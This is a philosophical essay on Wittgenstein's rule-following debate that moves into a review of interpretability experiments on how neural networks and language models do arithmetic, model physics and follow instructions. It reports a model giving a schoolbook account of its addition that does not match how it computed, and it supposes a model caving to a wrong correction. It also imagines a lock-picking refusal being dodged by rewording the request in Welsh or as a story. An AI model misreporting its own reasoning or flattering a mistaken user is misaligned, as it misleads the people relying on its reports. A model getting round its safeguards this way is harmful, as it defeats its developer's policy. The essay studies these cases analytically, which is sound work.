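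In *Malcolm on Language and Rules*, Baker and Hacker (1990) repeated that a shared language requires agreement, but maintained that we can still say a person has a language even if nobody shares his signs. Malcolm had called this a less striking thought than the one he found in Wittgenstein. They replied that it "has the merit of being a true thought", and that it was Wittgenstein's thought too. Malcolm had suspected that they found it obvious that a man who had always been alone could follow a rule, and so couldn't believe that a philosopher as great as Wittgenstein had denied it. He had some sympathy with them, because he felt the same inclination.

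### Following a rule "privately"

In section 202 Wittgenstein wrote that following a rule is a practice, that thinking one is following a rule is not following it, and that nobody can therefore follow a rule "privately". Baker and Hacker take the German word *Praxis* here to mean repeated activity, not joint activity, which is also how they read section 199. Malcolm took the section to mean that one individual's actions cannot fix what a rule means, whether he performs them in private or in public. This is a strained reading of "privately", because a solitary man who signals with flags on an open beach isn't doing it privately in any ordinary sense.

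Malcolm did argue for his reading, however. He thought that if a man who had never belonged to a society made up a rule for himself, there would be "no foothold" for the distinction between following the rule and merely thinking he was following it. A sign can be used incorrectly only if there is a way of using it that doesn't depend on how the speaker uses it. Malcolm and Benjamin Armstrong, whom he quotes, held that only other speakers could provide such a way of using it.

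Suppose that a lifelong Crusoe cuts a notch in a post every morning. After an illness he finds only 26 notches between one full moon and the next, although there have always been 29 or 30. He decides that he slept through some mornings and cuts three more notches. He seems to have the distinction that Malcolm denied him, because he thought he was cutting one notch for each day and then found that he was wrong. He noticed his mistake by looking at the moon, not by asking a neighbour. Malcolm could say that cutting extra notches is just another thing the man does, perhaps because he likes the look of a longer row. We would have to know more about him to exclude this, but the same would be true of a village that met to cut extra notches in its post.

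Malcolm might still worry that Crusoe can make any answer right by changing his rule. Blackburn accepts that there is nothing wrong with replacing yesterday's rule with a better one. But this is different from being faithful to yesterday's rule, and deciding that he was faithful to it doesn't make it true. If Crusoe gets tired of counting every day, he can start counting only the dry ones, but he will still have missed three mornings under the old rule.

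Blackburn therefore accepts Wittgenstein's claim that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it, but says this doesn't show that private rule-following is impossible. That conclusion needs a further argument about what a practice has to be. He complains that commentators often omit this argument, and that the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke simply announced that by "practice" Wittgenstein meant the practice of a community.

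### The cave-man and the castaway

Some remarks in Part VI of the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* are more directly about people on their own. In one of them, a cave-man amuses himself by drawing a regular sequence of figures on the wall of his cave. Wittgenstein denied that the man is following the general expression of a rule. He added that the drawings don't count as rule-governed merely because *we* could supply an expression that fits them.

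Malcolm used this example to argue that regularity is not enough and that agreement between people is also necessary. The example supports the first claim better than the second, because the reason Wittgenstein gave does not depend on the man being alone. A whole tribe might decorate its caves in a regular way without ever using an expression of a rule. Dummett's Crusoe is alone, but he uses something like one when he consults his diagrams.

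A few lines later, Wittgenstein wrote that he could certainly give himself a rule and follow it. But he asked whether it isn't a rule only because it is *analogous* to what people call a rule in their dealings with one another. Malcolm concluded that there are rules only in human practices and in things analogous to them. Someone who holds the individual view could accept this and say that what Crusoe does with his diagrams is analogous enough.

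Wittgenstein also asked whether there could be arithmetic without agreement between those who calculate, and whether a solitary person could calculate or follow a rule. He then asked whether these questions were perhaps like "Can a solitary person carry on a trade?" A man obviously can't trade with nobody, but Baker and Hacker said the questions were clearly not alike. Malcolm was surprised that they attributed this answer to Wittgenstein. He thought Wittgenstein would have found it as comical to suppose that someone who had always been alone could do arithmetic as to suppose that he could trade. In effect, they disagreed about whether calculating is like the islander's shells, which became money only when a trader arrived, or like his map, which was useful before anyone else saw it. Wittgenstein wrote "perhaps" and gave no answer, so the passage doesn't help either side much.

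Baker and Hacker thought it significant that Wittgenstein explicitly discussed Robinson Crusoe. He wrote in a manuscript that a visitor to a foreign country can usually tell when somebody is giving an order, but that it would be much harder to recognise that a "Robinson" was giving himself an order in a language we didn't know. Malcolm replied that nothing in this remark suggests the man had always been alone. Defoe's Crusoe grew up among other people, and any castaway who spoke a language unfamiliar to us would fit Wittgenstein's description.

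Another remark in the manuscript is harder for Malcolm to explain. Wittgenstein imagined a human being, perhaps a cave-man, who "always spoke only to himself". He thought we could conceive of a case in which we would say that the man is considering what to do, decides, and then orders himself to act, for instance if he made simple drawings that we could interpret. Malcolm again found no suggestion of lifelong isolation, but the word "always" seems to suggest it. If Wittgenstein had believed that someone who had always been alone could not give himself an order, we would expect him to mention that the cave-man had once had company.

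Malcolm had a better point about drawings. Wittgenstein had also imagined a man who lives alone and draws the things around him in a "picture-language" that others could easily understand. Malcolm observed that a small child may draw a recognisable house before it knows any words. The child isn't using a symbol that it could apply correctly or incorrectly, so the fact that we can recognise a man's drawings doesn't show that he has a language.

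The people in section 243 who speak only in monologue raise the same difficulty. Malcolm suggested that they might be monks whose order forbids them to speak to one another. He also quoted H. O. Mounce's suggestion that some terrible affliction had made a whole population lose interest in each other. Both stories fit the text, but so does one in which the people have never talked to anybody. Wittgenstein didn't mention their past, either because he thought it made no difference or because he assumed they had grown up like everyone else.

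John Canfield tried to reconcile the two sides. According to Verheggen's *The community view revisited* (2007), he argued that Wittgenstein held both that language is essentially communal and that a Crusoe isolated from birth could conceivably speak or follow rules. He thought the claims were compatible if we don't treat either as part of a theory of language. This has some plausibility, since we can call chess a game for two players without denying that one person might play both sides. Verheggen objects that without the theory, the claims no longer tell us anything illuminating about language. In her view, Canfield makes the first claim trivial and leaves a good deal of theory in the second. The chess analogy has the same weakness, because it leaves open whether chess could have existed if nobody had ever had an opponent.

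### Which community, and when?

Malcolm believed that someone who follows a rule must once have belonged to a community, but not that other people must be around now. He pointed out that he calculated his income tax alone, and that if he were shipwrecked he would keep his English and his arithmetic, at least for a time. Baker and Hacker required only that a practice be sharable, as they put it, so that other people could learn the rule even if nobody ever did. Kripke held a third view, that we can count a lifelong Crusoe as following rules if we apply our own criteria to him.

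Each of the imaginary cases meets some of these requirements but not others. The inhabitants of the two-minute country have company but no past. A castaway once lived among other people but is now alone. A lifelong Crusoe has always been alone, though a visitor could learn how he counts the days. The diarist who writes "S" for his sensation may live in a city, but on Wittgenstein's account nobody could learn from him how to use the sign.

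Ayer denied all three requirements, but his islander is a counterexample only to the first two. Man Friday learns the islander's names for the birds, so the example doesn't show that a person could follow a rule nobody else could learn. Ayer needed his separate argument about memory and aches to show that. Baker and Hacker can therefore agree with him about the birds and disagree with him about the aches, whereas Malcolm has to disagree about both.

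Malcolm thought it wasn't enough for his opponents to say that a practice must be sharable, since "something is sharable only if there is something to be shared". He thought that the sounds made by a man who had always been alone would be only something the man does, and would have no meaning apart from his making them. Malcolm is right that sharing requires something to share. A cook can share a recipe that she has never told anyone only because she already has a recipe. But the dispute is about whether Crusoe already has something to share, so Malcolm can't assume that he has nothing.

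Baker and Hacker can't say that a man is following a rule just because others could learn to do what he does. A visitor could learn to whistle a thrush's repeated phrase, but the thrush still wouldn't be following a rule. If Crusoe is following a rule when he cuts his notches, something other than the presence of other people has to distinguish him from the thrush. The most promising difference is that he recounts the notches when they don't match the moon's phases, and treats the missing ones as his mistake.

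## What do experiments show about rule-like behaviour in trained networks?

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, switch off one part and run the same sum again, whereas someone who wants to know how a schoolchild or a lifelong Crusoe gets a result can only watch and ask questions. Several groups have used these methods to find out how networks produce answers that fit a rule. Many chose arithmetic, so their experiments resemble the philosophers' examples.

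A neural network is a long calculation that contains many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It turns an input, such as two numbers to be added, into a score for each possible output, and the output with the highest score is its answer. The weights start out roughly random, so the first answers are useless. During training, a program compares the network's scores with the right answers and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The researchers choose the examples and the measure of error, but nobody writes a rule for addition into the weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is first trained on ordinary text, where the right answer is whatever comes next.

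### A network that memorised first

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They used the numbers from 0 to 112, with 0 following 112, so 55 + 71 equals 13 instead of 126. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

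The network soon gave the right answer for every pair in its training set but did badly on other pairs, which suggested that it had memorised a list. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training set its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of late jump *grokking*.

To find out how the network was now adding, Nanda and colleagues examined its weights. They found that it gave each number a position on a circle, and that it used five such circles. On a given circle, each number is *k*/113 of a full turn further round than the one before, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The network then combined the angles of the two numbers into the angle of their sum, using formulas from school trigonometry such as

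cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Finally, it gave each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which has its highest value, 1, when *c* is the right answer.

A single circle would leave very little margin for error. On the circle with *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But on the circle with *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. When the network adds up the scores from all five circles, the right answer's total is clearly the highest.

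To test whether the circles in the weights affected the network's answers, the researchers removed each circle's contribution to the final scores. The error increased every time. With all five circles removed, the network did no better than chance. When the researchers kept only the five circles and removed everything else, the error fell by 70%. This is good evidence that the network was using the circles and that the rest of what it contained was making its answers less accurate.

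The researchers also applied these tests to earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising and did not use the circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training pairs increasingly depended on them, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers were disappearing from the weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations of the same mathematical family, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised material drowning out the general method. So a network can fail on new examples even when most of a general method is already in place.

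Wittgenstein's objector thought there must be a moment when a connection forms in the pupil's brain and he begins to read. In this network, researchers could watch the connection form, but it took thousands of passes. If 55 + 71 was one of the training pairs, then on the researchers' account the network was partly remembering and partly calculating the answer 13 on its 5,000th pass.

Nanda and colleagues argue that the network gives up a list that already worked because of *weight decay*, a part of the training program that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours a compact method over a long list. Without this or something similar, their networks never got beyond memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory in which a memorising mechanism competes with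 a generalising one. They predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or go back to memorising, if it was trained further on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this. The review also reports that Liu and colleagues could produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, and that they found grokking in tasks other than arithmetic.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The evidence supports the part about memorisation. But these results concern only how the network computes, so it is harder to conclude from them that a network that only adds on a circle *understands* anything.

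### The clock and the pizza

Even when one network adds by combining angles, others trained on the same sums often do not, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two networks to add on a circle of 59 numbers. One had a standard *attention* mechanism, which lets a network multiply information from the two inputs together. In the other, they held this mechanism constant so that it could not do this. Both networks got every sum right.

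The network with attention worked much like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied, using a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. They call the other network's method the Pizza, which is easiest to follow on a clock face. The pairs that add up to 4 include 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9, since 16 o'clock is 4 o'clock. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line from the 2 to the 8. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum without adding the angles, by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, as if the face were a pizza cut into slices.

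The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, while 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross, so the midpoint can't be used to tell the two sums apart. On a circle of 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but a single pizza is unreliable for pairs that are nearly opposite. The trained network gets round this by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

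The two networks could be distinguished by their scores but not by their answers, since neither made mistakes. The Pizza network's score for the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were, and the Clock network's didn't. On a measure that runs from 0, when this distance accounts for all the variation in the scores, to 1, when it accounts for none, the Pizza network got 0.17 and the Clock network got 0.85.

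Removing circles from the networks also revealed the difference between them. When the researchers left the Pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for pairs at certain distances. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network 100%. Quine wanted a test that would show which of two equivalent grammars was in a speaker's mind, and there is such a test for these two networks.

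Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks with varying amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks switched quite abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock. Among the networks that learned the task perfectly, only about a third of those with one layer and roughly a tenth of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers did not work out how the remaining networks added. So even a complete account of how one network does a task is weak evidence about how another does it.

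Some networks add in a way that is closer to the method taught in school. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Quirke and Barez on networks trained to add multi-digit numbers. These networks split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different procedures for different positions.

### Sums in a language model

A language model learns arithmetic while learning to continue text of all kinds. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models, the largest with 70 billion weights, complete short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used numbers small enough for a model to treat each as a single symbol, which for their main model meant numbers up to 1000.

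The researchers ran the model on one arithmetic problem, replaced the output of a single component with its output from a different problem, and measured how far this changed the answer. They narrowed down the parts involved to individual *neurons*, the smallest units of the calculation. For any one operation, such as subtraction, about 200 neurons in each of the relevant layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to get the answers right.

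Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No such neuron can subtract by itself. But suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers from 140 to 165. Only the correct answer, 158, is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb that helps with some cases.

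The researchers could sort 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, the model's accuracy on sums to which that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other sums. We should expect this partial loss if several heuristics contribute to each answer, since the others still work when one is switched off. Switching off the neurons relevant to a particular sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of irrelevant ones.

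When the model got a sum wrong, the better explanation was that its neurons gave the right answer less support, partly because some failed to respond to sums they should have covered. A neuron for even numbers might miss 226, for instance. Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that too few heuristics applied to these sums, but slightly more applied to them than to the sums the model got right.

The researchers also studied versions of one model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different stages of its training. They found that the heuristics built up gradually, with no late switch from a list to a method. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's correct answers in the earliest version tested. But that version was saved after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps and was already good at arithmetic, so the model might have gone through a memorising phase before then.

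Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The contrast with an algorithm is less sharp than it sounds, because the network with five circles also adds up partial scores, none of which determines the answer on its own. If a model's heuristics always gave the sum to within a range of ten consecutive numbers, and always gave its last digit, the model could combine the two and never make a mistake. So the bag is unreliable because its heuristics have gaps, not because it contains many of them.

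The study has acknowledged limits. It covered patterns that people find easy to recognise, and a model may rely on others. Schoolbook addition also works on single digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might add quite differently from those tested. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts left them no room to write out their working.

### Asking a model how it added

Unlike the small networks, a language model can be asked how it got its answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in a March 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and traced the parts of the network that contributed to the answer, 95. They found two main routes, one that roughly estimated the total and one that determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these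 produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model for its method, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The reply gives a correct method for adding 36 and 59, but it isn't how the network got 95. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein distinguishes between giving a reason and giving a cause. The schoolbook method is a good reason for thinking that the answer is 95, and someone who doubted it could go through the steps and be convinced, but it is false as a report of what caused the answer. Similarly, a teacher who simply remembers that 8 + 7 is 15 may tell her class that you take 2 from the 7 to make 10.

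The mismatch between how a language model explains addition and how it adds isn't surprising. The model learned to produce text like its training text, which contains many explanations of how to carry but no description of the model's internal workings. Its ability to explain addition and its ability to add may therefore have developed separately, and success at one is poor evidence about the other.

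The example concerns one sum and a small model that answered before it explained. If a user tells a model to write out its working first, the written steps become part of the input from which it produces the answer, so the working may affect the answer. One could test this by changing the written "carry 1" to "carry 0". If the model then answers 85, the answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 95, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

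### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that they move in ellipses, but he had no law of gravity. Newton's law later explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's laws couldn't solve. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law.

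Researchers simulated planets moving round a sun according to Newton's laws, and trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further, giving it 1% of the true gravitational forces on planets in our solar system and having it predict the rest. A network that had been relying on Newton's law should do this well, because the law gives the force directly, but this network's predictions were poor.

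In a larger test, the network learned to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. The researchers took the network's predictions for five samples of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. According to Newton, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The program found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out the distance. When the researchers trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

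This comparison may be a little unfair to the network. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the planet's path round a much heavier sun hardly does, so a network given only positions may lack information that the comparison model received directly. That could explain some of the bad predictions, but it would hardly explain why distance is missing from the formula.

Vafa and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their work on Othello, a two-player board game in which the list of moves completely determines the position. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, given as bare lists of moves, until the move the networks ranked highest was legal about 90% of the time. They then gave the networks small new tasks in which the right output depended only on the position. If a network keeps track of the board, it should treat two games alike when they lead to the same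 position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, scored 0.70. A transformer of the same design that had not been trained on Othello scored 0.71.

When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, many of the reconstructions were wrong, but the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. The networks seem to have retained only as much of the position as they needed to produce a legal move. An observer who saw only their moves could easily have concluded that they were keeping track of the whole board.

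These tests show what a network tends to do when it learns something new. They are less direct evidence of how it made its original predictions, because further training changes the weights. A network might contain the right information about orbits but not use it when learning about forces. Still, Vafa and colleagues' results are a strong warning against concluding from a network's accurate predictions that it has learned a law, since anyone who saw only the predicted orbits would have had every reason to think the network had learned Newton's law.

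### A list of letters and a language made of them

Malcolm and Ryle both used parrots to show that making the correct sound proves little. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", and many people have since taken the phrase to mean that these models only reproduce superficial patterns in their training text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) by describing invented languages to several models. The languages went against the usual patterns of English, and the descriptions contained no examples of the required output.

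In one of their experiments, the researchers separated the effect of an instruction from the effect of the material it mentions. They collected pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as *qw*. In one prompt, they asked for a story of about 20 sentences in English. In another, they listed the rare pairs but still asked for a story in ordinary English. In a third, they presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely tend to repeat what they have just read, the list should have much the same effect whether or not they are told to use it.

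Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The researchers had removed surrounding material from the outputs of three models, for which the median share of rare pairs was as follows.

| Model | No list | List, but story in English | List as a new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, reasoning step by step | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

Merely listing the pairs had some effect on every model. Instructing the models to use them had a much larger effect on all except Llama 3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 used hardly any rare pairs, and its answers to the two prompts that contained the list did not differ reliably.

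These figures are strong evidence against the idea that the models were only echoing the prompt. They don't show that the new language had a grammar, since random output could also contain a high share of rare pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts differed in more than the instruction. Because of a copying error, they also used fewer versions of the English-story prompt than planned.

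A harder task comes closer to Winch's demand that a pupil do something he couldn't have copied. The models had to translate between two invented languages under about 15 conditions. In one language, for example, *-qw* marks the past, *-jx* the present and *-kz* the future, while in the other *-jx* marks the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future. A model that carried the endings over unchanged would get every tense wrong. Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning sometimes produced the exact answer. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 telltale phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one of these, in unrelated contexts, so the model was probably not remembering a translation.

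Another version of the task required answers made up mostly of numerals and punctuation marks, with no characters from the prompt. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 for similarity to the right answer. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and GPT-4o had 0.06. OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Zimmerman and colleagues note that they can't tell from the outputs whether a model failed to represent the rules or represented them but couldn't produce the unfamiliar symbols. The successes don't show how a model reached its answers either. All these models are well behind the best ones of 2026, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

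### Three ways of adding, four tests

Suppose a company sells a network that adds numbers up to 999 but won't reveal how the network was trained. The network gives 125 for 68 + 57. It may have memorised its sums, carry from column to column, or combine many rules of thumb. Based on the experiments, a tester should expect roughly the following.

| Test | Memorised sums | Carrying | Rules of thumb |
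|---|---|---|---|
| Sums that were not in the training set | Mostly wrong | Right | Mostly right |
| Pattern of mistakes | No connection with the digits | Mistakes share a digit pair or a carry | Mistakes where the support for the right answer is weak |
| Switching off one part | Unrelated sums go wrong | All sums that need that step go wrong | Many related sums become less reliable |
| Asking for the method | Possibly the schoolbook method | Possibly the schoolbook method | Possibly the schoolbook method |

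New sums are the best way to detect memorising, if the tester knows they are new. That is hard to know with a language model, because its training text may contain almost anything. Changing familiar questions slightly can help. Zimmerman and colleagues cite work by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who made controlled changes to school-level word problems and found that models which had done well on the originals could do worse on the changed versions. But new sums cannot distinguish between methods that are all general, such as the Clock and the Pizza. Nor do longer numbers reliably separate carrying from rules of thumb, because a network could carry perfectly across three columns and have no way of dealing with a fourth.

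A tester can study a network's mistakes without access to its weights, but a good network makes very few. Zhong and colleagues had to damage their network before the mistakes appeared.

Switching off parts of a network can separate all three hypotheses, and it can also show whether a pattern in the weights affects the answers. Evans could only imagine a stroke that would make a speaker forget one name, but researchers can produce the equivalent in a network repeatedly. Errors are easier to interpret than unchanged answers, because if the answers stay the same, the part may have been unused, or other parts may have compensated for its loss, as the remaining heuristics did in the language models. Researchers also have to decide which parts belong together before switching them off, and a wrong grouping could make an orderly procedure look disorganised.

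The row about asking for the method is the same in every column because a language model could have learned the schoolbook explanation whichever way it adds. Asking still shows whether the model can explain carrying, which matters to someone who wants a tutor. If the reply describes carrying, the tester can also compare the model's activity on sums that need a carry, such as 68 + 57, with its activity on sums that don't, such as 61 + 27, and then switch off the parts that are active only when a carry is needed.

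## Is a trained AI system following rules?

If the tester finds that the company's network carries from column to column, she knows how it adds, but she can't conclude that it is following the rule for carrying, since a pocket calculator carries too. The philosophers in this dispute required more: a right and a wrong way of acting, a grasp of what counts as doing the same thing, self-correction, reasons and, for some of them, membership of a practice. Unlike a calculator, a language model has something that at least resembles most of these. Take a model that adds 68 and 57, writes grammatical English, and refuses to tell a user how to pick the lock on his neighbour's shed.

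### Whose standard is it?

The model can go wrong in all three activities. It can answer 115, write "she go home", or violate its developer's policy by explaining the lock to a burglar. But the dog with the sugar can also go wrong by its owner's standard, so we need to know where the model's standards come from.

Language models usually go through two phases of training, each with its own standard. In the first, the standard is whatever comes next in the training text. If the text is a message from a careless speller, a model may meet this standard by misspelling a word. The second phase is *fine-tuning*. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes one popular method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which the model produces several responses to the same prompt and people compare them by how well they keep to selected norms, such as honesty. Training then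 makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this feedback gives the model's outputs a function beyond predicting words. If the raters mark down false answers, the standard concerns the world and not just which words usually follow which, so an output can fail at its function. This seems right, but a heart that pumps weakly also fails at its function, and it isn't following a rule. Like Sellars's account of the bee, the argument explains how behaviour can have a standard, but it doesn't show that anyone grasps that standard.

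Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, concludes that the standards belong entirely to people. On his view, an answer of 115 is wrong, but it isn't the model's *mistake*, because the model never committed itself to anything. The distinction is useful and fits the dog well. But the pupil also got his standard from somebody else, so the human origin of the model's standards can't be what distinguishes it from the pupil.

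### Does it go on in the same way?

Winch required the learner to grasp what counts as doing the same as his teacher. For addition, the best evidence of this is how the model does on sums that were not in its training data, and the experiments show that some networks have general methods. For grammar, a prior question is whether a model could grasp norms from text alone.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued against something close to this with a story about two castaways on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. When a bear attacks the other castaway, he asks how to defend himself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be no help, because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks. In *Pragmatic Norms Are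 All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) replies that the octopus may only need more conversation of the same kind. If it had also listened to two islanders who talked only about fending off bears with sticks, it could give excellent advice. He thinks speakers' norms leave patterns in what they say, and a language model can infer the norms from those patterns, though he leaves open whether it understands them.

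Any finite record fits many norms, and this one is full of mistakes. But it also includes people's corrections, in grammar books, editors' comments and apologies for typing errors. The chess observer got the same kind of evidence from hearing a player mutter "sorry", so Gubelmann's claim is plausible for grammar. It doesn't follow that the model is guided by what it has inferred, since an anthropologist can work out the rules of a ritual without taking part in it.

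Refusals are a better place to apply Winch's requirement, because requests can be similar in wording but not in purpose, or the reverse. Suppose a model's policy is not to help anyone get into a building without the owner's permission, and a user asks in English how to pick the lock on his neighbour's shed. He might instead ask in Welsh, or ask for a short story in which a burglar explains each step. He might also be locked out of his own shed and ask how to pick that lock. Under the policy, the Welsh request is the same as the English one, the story request probably is too, and the request about his own shed is different. If the model refuses the English request and the locked-out owner but answers the other two, it is going on in the same way by some standard other than the policy's, perhaps whether the request contains the English words "pick" and "lock".

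There is more evidence when the rule is in the prompt, such as the translations between invented languages. Zimmerman and colleagues also defined an ideal pattern of rule-following, in which the output is affected by the instruction to use the rare pairs of letters but not by just seeing them. The researchers had not expected any model to meet this ideal, and none did, though GPT-4o came closest. A person might well fail too, since someone who has just read a list of odd words is more likely to use one. The models' results suggest that an instruction and a tendency to echo can shape the same output.

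### Does it correct itself?

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton gives the example of a user who asks what Paris is known for. The model lists the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user says that he meant Paris, Texas, and the model apologises and mentions that town's replica of the tower. Leighton attributes this response to fine-tuning. Raters preferred responses that admitted and corrected errors, so the model became more likely to produce an apology and a correction when a user objects. He adds that the model may make the same mistake in a new conversation, which he takes to show that no genuine revision occurred.

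This last point proves less than it seems to. A man who can't form new memories might add up a column wrongly, notice when he counts the coins, correct the total and make the same slip the next morning. We would say that he has a terrible memory, but we wouldn't deny that he was following a rule when he corrected himself. It matters more whether the model changes its answer only when the answer was wrong. A tester can check this by objecting to a right answer, as the teacher did when crossing out the pupil's correct 10. Suppose the tester tells the model that 68 + 57 is 115. If the model apologises and agrees, it is only responding to disapproval. If it keeps to 125 and points out the missing ten, that is better evidence that it grasps addition. The training Leighton describes could produce either response, depending on whether the raters checked who was right before they rewarded an apology.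 So the tester should make many objections, half of them mistaken.

Besides a user's objection, a system's own output can be a trigger. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small networks that started with no language. Each network, or *agent*, could see only its own state but needed to know its partner's, and the two could exchange only seven different signals. The channel sometimes garbled a signal, and each agent received an echo of what had gone out. When the echo didn't match the signal an agent had been about to send, the agent was 14 percentage points more likely to signal again at the next step. Agents trained with an echo from some other round, which carried no information about their own signal, learned to ignore it.

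This only partly resembles someone noticing a slip of the tongue. When the researchers forced an agent to send the wrong signal and it signalled again, it sent the signal it had originally selected only 5% of the time and repeated the wrong one 39% of the time. A pupil who has written 11 instead of 10 doesn't usually correct the mistake by writing 11 again. Still, the extra signal made the partner more accurate on average.

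### Can it give reasons?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook explanation of its sum gave a reason for the answer, but not the cause. A tester could check whether a justification matters to the model by pointing out a flaw in it and seeing whether the answer changes. Someone who has shown by counting that 8 + 7 is 15, and then learns that he skipped a number, has a reason to reconsider his answer. If a model accepts that every step of its argument was wrong but repeats the conclusion with the same confidence, the argument probably didn't matter to it.

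Fenoglio also reviews some evidence about models' reports on themselves. In one study, researchers fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, and the models could then describe that behaviour when asked. In another, Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether this affected what the model reported about its own state. He found that the model had a limited ability to report on its state, which was highly unreliable and depended on the context. Fenoglio objects that such studies find only correlations between internal states and reports. He is right that reporting something accurately isn't the same as having a reason for it. A patient may correctly report that his knee jerks when the doctor taps it, without having any reason for jerking it.

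A good test for refusals would be a case in which the policy's wording conflicts with its purpose. Suppose the neighbour has collapsed inside his locked shed and can't give anyone permission to open it. If a model responds with instructions for opening the door and the explanation that the policy was meant to prevent burglary, it has done something Winch expected only from an agent capable of reflection. A single success would be weak evidence, because the training text may contain many discussions of emergencies and rules. Success across a long series of unfamiliar conflicts would be harder to attribute to the training text.

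### Does it take part in the practice?

Fenoglio would not accept any of these tests as decisive. He argues that matching a pattern is never enough for following a rule, because a rule-follower must take part in a practice where others can challenge, correct and hold him to account. He relies on Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements to make claims. In a conversation with a language model, he says, only the human keeps score. The human decides whether an output is correct and answers for what happens if someone acts on it, and the output counts for something only if people take it up. Fenoglio holds that these conditions don't depend on how capable the model is, and that a better model is only easier to mistake for a participant.

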